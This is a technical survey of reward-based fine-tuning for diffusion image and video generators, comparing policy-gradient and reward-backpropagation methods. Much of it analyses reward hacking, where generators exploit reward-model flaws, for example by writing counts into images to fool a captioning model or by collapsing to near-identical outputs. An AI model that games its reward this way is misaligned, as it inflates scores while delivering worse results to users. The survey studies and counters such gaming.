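Policy gradients also work with rewards that backpropagation can't use. For the caption-based reward, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Derivatives can't pass through the caption's text, but DDPO still made the pictures match their prompts much better. The untuned model had always failed on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient can't learn from such a prompt alone, because no attempt earns a higher reward than the others. Black and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the model learned from easier prompts.

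One way around the problem is to train a differentiable substitute for the reward, as AlignProp does for file size. *DOLLAR* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this for video with a latent reward model, a small network that learns to predict the original reward directly from the compressed video. This network's gradient trains the generator, so the original reward doesn't have to be differentiable, and the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder or a large reward model. *DOLLAR* also trains the generator to work in four steps instead of 50. The resulting model makes ten-second videos and scores 82.57 on VBench, a general test of video quality, higher than the 50-step model it learned from. Because that score reflects both the four-step training and the reward training, it doesn't measure how much the latent reward model contributes. A similar reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based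 Rewards* (2026) works with both reward gradients and reinforcement learning.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

DDPO is no longer the main reinforcement learning method to compare against. Most newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a technique from language models, to these generators. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), work around Flow-GRPO has grown rapidly since mid-2025 and now covers video, speech and 3D objects as well as images.

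GRPO generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and replaces each raw reward with its standing in the group. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, give the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four images score 5, 6, 6 and 7, their normalized values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the best image more probable and the worst less probable, and an easy prompt doesn't get more weight just because all its images score well. Flow-matching models normally add no randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds noise at each generation step during training to provide the variation the policy gradient needs.

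People usually generate images without this noise, and a model trained with it scores lower that way. Sheng and colleagues used DDPO to raise a model's average ImageReward score from 0.32 to 0.92 with the random sampler, but the same model scored 0.84 with the deterministic one. AlignProp avoids this loss because it trains with the deterministic sampler.

GRPO also still needs many images. *GDRO* (2026) reports that 576 images per update was the smallest number that worked for Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1, whereas DRaFT's largest runs on Stable Diffusion used 16. Flow-GRPO took 149 GPU-hours to train FLUX.1 to write legible text over 400 updates, and a score corrected for reward hacking started to fall after about 100 updates. DanceGRPO behaved similarly but was slower. Standard GRPO methods also discard their generated images after training on them. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reduces this waste by reusing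 them.

Even so, the best direct comparison doesn't favor plain reward backpropagation. In *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026), researchers from ETH Zurich, Google and two other universities trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of HPSv2 and a CLIP-based score of how well images match their prompts. Both rewards are differentiable, so every method could use them:

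| Method | GPU-hours | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 122.2 | 0.348 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT, $K=1$ | 128.1 | 0.308 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DRaFT, $K=3$ | 128.0 | 0.329 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT, $K=1$, with StitchVM | 94.8 | 0.348 | 1.47 | 0.69 |
| DiffusionNFT | 191.5 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 84.7 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 0.68 |

Flow-GRPO-Fast saves time by training on only a few of the denoising steps. DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method, learns from the contrast between good and bad images. GenEval tests whether the right objects appear in a picture. Neither GenEval nor ImageReward was part of the training reward. With about the same computing time, Flow-GRPO-Fast beat both versions of DRaFT on HPSv2 and ImageReward and roughly tied with the $K=3$ version on GenEval.

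StitchVM, the researchers' own method, removes much of DRaFT's disadvantage. It joins the first layers of the generator to the last layers of a reward model, so the combined network can score an image that is still noisy. Training can then stop denoising at a random step and backpropagate from there, so the gradient reaches the early steps without passing through a long chain of later ones. Building the combined network takes about ten GPU-hours for each reward.

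This comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers had a reason to show that plain DRaFT could be improved, and they didn't test AlignProp's random $K$. Clark and colleagues raised HPSv2 by 0.077 with $K=1$ on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, about three times the gain here. Different prompts and the combined reward may explain part of the difference, but DRaFT's settings in this comparison may also have been less than ideal.

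*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports the opposite result for speed. On FLUX, reward gradients changed the images noticeably within 30 training steps, while GRPO needed more than 100. Both results can be true, because this one counts steps rather than hours and describes the first visible change. Reward gradients may start faster and still end with a lower score. Neither result shows an advantage close to 25-fold.

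Reinforcement learning has also kept getting faster. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a method that learns from pairs of images and reaches a given reward 19 times faster than standard Flow-GRPO and five times faster than a version with fewer sampling steps. It needs so few images that a person can replace the reward model, and the researchers trained a generator this way over 50 rounds of feedback. The method in *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) matches DiffusionNFT's results 1.9 to 4.6 times faster. *FlowAWR* (2026) reports using half as much computing time per round as TempFlow-GRPO, another recent variant. These comparisons use different baselines, so they can't be combined into one ranking.

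Reward backpropagation has improved too, although *Reward Score Matching* (2026) still describes the full gradient's memory use as prohibitive for large models. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) run the generator once without gradients and store every step. They then rerun a few steps, which can come from anywhere in the run, with gradients and treat the others as constants. Memory use depends only on the number of steps they rerun, and the gradient can't grow as it does in a long chain because it passes through at most one other step. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two FLUX models, the three versions of their method beat earlier reward-gradient methods on most measures.

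Adjoint Matching, introduced by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues in 2024, also uses reward gradients but has a different goal. AlignProp pushes the average reward as high as it can. Adjoint Matching aims for a specific distribution of images:

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(r(x))$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the original model. An image that scores one point higher than another becomes about 2.7 times more probable relative to it, but images that the original model would almost never produce remain rare. The time to reach a high reward is therefore a poor measure of this method, because exceeding the reward of the target distribution is an error.

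For video, there is some evidence that developers have chosen reinforcement learning despite VADER's results. *Geo-Align* (2026) uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a video model to follow a given camera path. It takes its methods for scaling rewards and weighting denoising steps from LongCat-Video, an open video generator. To save time, it adds randomness and trains only within a moving window of denoising steps. These are only two projects, and they don't show which method the companies behind the leading closed video models use.

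## How over-optimizing the reward shows, and what limits it

A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. It can be split into the quality it stands for and an error:

$$\tilde{R}(x) = R(x) + e(x)$$

The gradient that reaches the generator is $\nabla R + \nabla e$, where $R$ is the true reward and $e$ is the reward model's error, and training can't separate them. At first, fixing obvious flaws raises the score. As fewer flaws remain, $\nabla R$ shrinks and more of the gain in score comes from the error.

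For example, suppose fine-tuning changes only the strength $s$ of a painterly style. Let the true quality be $2s - s^2$ and the error $3s$, so the score is $5s - s^2$:

| Style strength $s$ | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.5 | −1.25 | 6.25 |

Quality peaks at $s = 1$, but the score keeps rising until $s = 2.5$. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) calls it reward hacking when scores rise while people judge the images worse, which here starts right after $s = 1$. *GARDO* (2025) more strictly requires the model that maximizes the score to have lower true quality than the model it started from. The model at $s = 2.5$ also meets that definition.

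Any method that raises the score can run into this problem, but reward gradients reach it in fewer updates. They also expose errors in the reward that random trials would rarely find. Suppose the error has the same sensitivity, $h$, to each of the $d$ numbers in a compressed image. Changing each number by $\delta$, up or down at random, typically changes the error by $h\delta\sqrt{d}$, because most of the effects cancel. Changing each by $\delta$ in the direction given by the gradient changes the error by $h\delta d$, which is 128 times as much for Stable Diffusion's 16,384 numbers.

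A generator can't fully exploit a reward's flaws, because the same weights produce every image, so it has to find a pattern that works across many pictures, such as a texture or a color palette. When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to make a classifier label bears, dogs and mice as cats, the animals kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. The classifier evidently relied more on texture than on shape. Clark and colleagues think a method that finds such flaws quickly can help people build a better reward.

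### From an unwanted style to a single image

The mildest sign of over-optimization is a style the prompt didn't ask for. Clark and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human preferences sometimes produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on HPSv2 also made pictures more colorful and less photorealistic. Users who like the style may not mind, but they have less control over the result.

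A more serious sign is that images stop matching their prompts. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it doesn't penalize a beautiful picture of the wrong animal. Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped AlignProp's aesthetic training early for this reason. They also note that such reward models are trained on small datasets.

Using the prompt in the reward only partly limits over-optimization. Clark and colleagues trained a model to increase the similarity that CLIP computes between an image and its prompt, and after many updates image quality got worse even as the similarity rose. A model trained with a reward for images that compress badly drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

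With further training, the images become alike. When Clark and colleagues compared methods on the aesthetic score, the images first improved and eventually became very similar, with high scores. The objective allows this because it rewards only the average score and has no term for variety. If one image has the highest aesthetic score, the best possible model under this objective generates that image for every prompt and every starting noise. A distribution with all its probability on one point is called a Dirac delta, which explains the title of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of lost diversity under reinforcement learning.

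Under full backpropagation, AlignProp's model collapsed and generated the same image whatever the prompt. Very large gradients may have caused this, rather than a flaw in the reward, even though it looks like an extreme case of over-optimization. A few huge updates can ruin a model before it has learned to exploit the reward. Full backpropagation is risky, but it doesn't have to end in collapse. Clark and colleagues also sent gradients through all 50 steps, with clipping, for 10,000 updates, and their average HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.303. HPSv2 depends on the prompt, so a model that made the same image for every prompt would be unlikely to improve like this.

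Prabhudesai and colleagues say that rewards that score single frames didn't lead to frozen or incoherent videos with VADER, but they report no measure of motion or coherence that would reveal milder forms of these problems.

Their donut video shows how hard it can be to tell exploitation from improvement. The added sprinkles helped the action classifier, but they may also make the donut easier for a viewer to recognize, and many donuts have sprinkles, so this could be a real improvement. But the prompt didn't ask for sprinkles, and they have nothing to do with eating. One test would be to repeat a single frame and run the classifier on that still video. If the score stayed high, most of the gain would have come from the donut's appearance. Another test would be to ask for a plain donut and see whether the sprinkles remain.

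### The same problem without reward gradients

Black and colleagues found equally severe failures with DDPO, which uses no reward gradients. When they rewarded their model for large JPEG files, its images eventually lost all recognizable content and became noise. Noise is hard to compress, so the problem was the choice of goal rather than an error in measuring it.

In another experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward came from LLaVA, the model that describes images. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the count. The generator was trained with DDPO, which works by trial and error without the reward's gradient, so a reward with an obvious loophole can be exploited even when training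 doesn't use its gradient.

Black and colleagues also noticed that nearly all images became more cartoon-like when they trained for prompt match. They suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly have been cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would mean the model was exploiting the reward.

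In a separate test, they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and checked the results with the aesthetic predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. They call this over-optimization significant but not severe or unreasonably fast, and the model still made high-quality images after 20,000 queries.

Newer reinforcement learning methods have the same weakness. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a wide range of rewards and found that models consistently reached high scores with unrealistic images full of artifacts. *GARDO* describes how Flow-GRPO made text legible at the expense of image quality when the reward depended on whether a text-reading program could read the words in a picture.

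*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also mentions an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three random seeds per method. As training raised the aesthetic score, they tracked prompt match with ImageReward and HPSv2, and diversity with LPIPS and DreamSim, two networks that estimate how different two images look.

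DRaFT and ReFL, which use reward gradients, over-optimized further than DDPO. They reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt match and diversity fell sharply. DDPO never reached comparable scores and still lost diversity quickly. AlignProp wasn't part of the comparison, but it probably behaves similarly because it uses the same kind of gradient as DRaFT, though its random truncation could make some difference.

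### What limits the damage

Prabhudesai and colleagues say that random truncation counters over-optimization in AlignProp, and they give the same reason for truncating in VADER. Truncation makes training more stable, but it doesn't fix the reward's flaws. In DRaFT's aesthetic experiments, the runs that sent the gradient through a single step also ended in near-identical images. AlignProp's appendix describes ReFL, another single-step method, as over-optimized after only 14 updates. The higher training scores that favor random truncation could also result from over-optimization. AlignProp's limitations section leaves the problem to future research.

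#### Early stopping

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped aesthetic training at the tenth epoch in the first version of the AlignProp paper and at the seventh in the revision. They don't explain the change or give a rule for finding the right epoch. Black and colleagues needed good DDPO models for their sample images, so they looked at the pictures and chose the last checkpoint before quality deteriorated. Choosing by eye works for a few prompts but is hard to repeat exactly. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* objects that early stopping halts training before a collapse without addressing its causes. That's true, but early stopping may be enough for someone who needs one good model.

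The aesthetic model in AlignProp's main table scored 8.94, but the one in the experiment that mixed two sets of weights scored only 7.13. One possible explanation is that the second model stopped early, while the first trained for all 100 epochs. If so, the images behind the 8.94 might no longer match their prompts, and the table has no column that would show this.

#### Scaling down the LoRA weights

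Clark and colleagues preferred a remedy that works after training. They multiply the added LoRA weights by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$h = Wx + \gamma\, BAx$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the original model, $\gamma = 1$ gives the fully fine-tuned one, and values in between produce a smooth transition. In the painterly-style example, a factor of 0.4 would bring the model back from $s = 2.5$ to the best value, $s = 1$. Clark and colleagues used 0.75 for sample images from their large model trained on three rewards.

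They compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained every model with HPSv2 as the reward and tested it with PickScore. LoRA scaling gave the best results. It also needs only one training run to cover every strength, while the penalty needs a separate run for each.

The comparison has two weaknesses. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, so they may share flaws that the test can't detect. Clark and colleagues also applied the penalty only to the last denoising step, so it didn't directly penalize changes to the noise predictions in the early steps, which determine the image's content. A penalty on every step might have worked better.

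#### Penalties for leaving the original model

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p\big), \qquad p^*(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The ideal result of training, $p^*$, has the same form as the target of Adjoint Matching, except that $\alpha$ controls how much a high score counts. One extra point multiplies a sample's relative probability by 2.7 when $\alpha$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A weak penalty (a small $\alpha$) therefore still allows something close to collapse.

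A strong penalty can also slow learning because, as *GARDO* points out, it keeps the new model close to the original, which is usually far from the best one. *GARDO* proposes a gated penalty that adapts during training, and also encourages diverse images. Black and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggesting that KL penalties may in practice do no more than early stopping.

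Kang and colleagues tested several methods that all include a KL penalty. In this experiment, the methods could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times. SEIKO trains a substitute for the predictor and backpropagates through it. SQDF, their own method, also uses a substitute but sends the gradient through only one denoising step. A second network then predicts the clean image directly, so no long chain is needed. The third method, PPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm on which DDPO builds:

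| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Judged by aesthetic score alone, SEIKO and SQDF look almost equally good, but SQDF's images match their prompts far better and are more than twice as diverse. Kang and colleagues ran the comparison to promote their own method, and SEIKO might do better with a stronger penalty. But the result shows that adding a KL penalty doesn't by itself guarantee much.

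SQDF also shows a trade-off between reward and diversity. It normally trains again on stored earlier images. Without this store, the aesthetic score rose from 7.87 to 8.06, and diversity fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Without the network that predicts the clean image, the score was 7.10 and diversity was 0.62. Higher scores came with lower diversity in each case, so a method can look safer just because it has optimized less.

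#### Rewarding diversity

Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety directly and failed. First they randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, so that the generator couldn't rely on any one of them. The images still lost their variety, even with 95% switched off. Then they added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. Diversity rose, but the aesthetic score fell and the images became overly stylized.

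One explanation, from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, is that noisy or broken images can differ greatly from each other, so a diversity reward may favor them over good pictures. The paper's own method gives a bonus at each denoising step, equal to the change in diversity since the previous step. Over a whole generation, these bonuses add up to the diversity of the finished images. This design is meant to keep the bonus from changing which model is best, but the paper warns that a model can still over-exploit it.

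#### Better feedback during training

Other researchers blame the way training distributes the reward over the denoising steps. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang and colleagues introduced TDPO-R, a policy-gradient method that gives each denoising step its own reward. A second network, the critic, estimates these rewards. The researchers found that the critic's most active neurons contributed to over-optimization, so they periodically reset those neurons.

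Two papers from August 2026 continue this line of work. *Explore or Converge?* argues that applying the same reward to successive denoising steps ignores their different roles and encourages shortcuts, such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. This may be part of the cause, but it can't be the whole cause, because a final image can exploit a flawed reward however training divides credit among the steps. *PAST* adds rewards for the middle of denoising and supports the idea with sample images, but still calls reward hacking an unresolved problem.

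For video, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) changes the reward itself. Its simplest version asks a vision-language model whether the video matches the prompt, and uses the log-probability of the desired answer as the reward. But a superficial feature can make "yes" more likely without fixing what is wrong with the video. The full method therefore asks separate questions about content, physics and picture quality, each answered with yes or no and a written explanation.

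The vision-language model writes reference answers before training. For physics and picture quality, it bases them on a real video with the same caption, and the researchers keep only examples where all the answers are "yes". Training then makes the reference answers more likely for the generated video. As in VADER, the gradient passes through only the last few denoising steps.

The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 5,000 captions and 24,000 questions. Its score on VBench-2.0, a broad test of video generation, rose from 52.99 to 55.38. The same model trained on VideoAlign, which gives each video a single score, reached 53.55. VBench-2.0 wasn't the training reward, so these results are better evidence than training scores. But the gain is modest, and a higher total doesn't prove that the model exploits its reward less. The method also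 used 16 GPUs with 80 GB each, compared with two or four smaller ones for VADER.

### How to judge a fine-tuned model

Neither AlignProp nor VADER reports a measure of diversity, and their main tables score each model with the reward it was trained on. DRaFT's results suggest how misleading such scores can be. Training on HPSv2 with $K=1$ raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.018, about 23% as much. The two rewards measure somewhat different preferences, so the gap isn't necessarily due to exploitation. But a score on the training reward clearly overstates the improvement a different judge would notice.

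The human studies favor both methods, but they are only a partial check on over-optimization. They cover only models trained on HPSv2, a reward that takes the prompt into account. The researchers ran no such study on the models trained for aesthetics, whose images they saw drift from their prompts. People also compared only two images or videos at a time, and no one can tell from one attractive picture of a cat whether the model draws nearly the same picture every time.

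Four checks would catch most of the failures described here:

- Score several checkpoints with a reward that played no part in training, preferably one built on a different base network. If that score falls while the training reward rises, use an earlier checkpoint or scale down the LoRA weights.
- Test whether images contain the requested objects in the right number. Include prompts for plain sketches and ordinary photographs, where an unwanted style is easiest to see, and look for writing that could fool the reward model.
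- Generate $n$ images per prompt from different starting noise and compute the average distance between them, using LPIPS or DreamSim as $d$:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Eight images give 28 pairs. The result can be compared with the untuned model's, and repeating the test across different prompts can catch a model that makes one image for everything. Having people compare sets of several images from each model, as well as single pictures, reveals repetition and catches noisy images that score well on diversity. A fair comparison of two training methods uses checkpoints with the same training reward, so that neither looks better only because it has optimized less.
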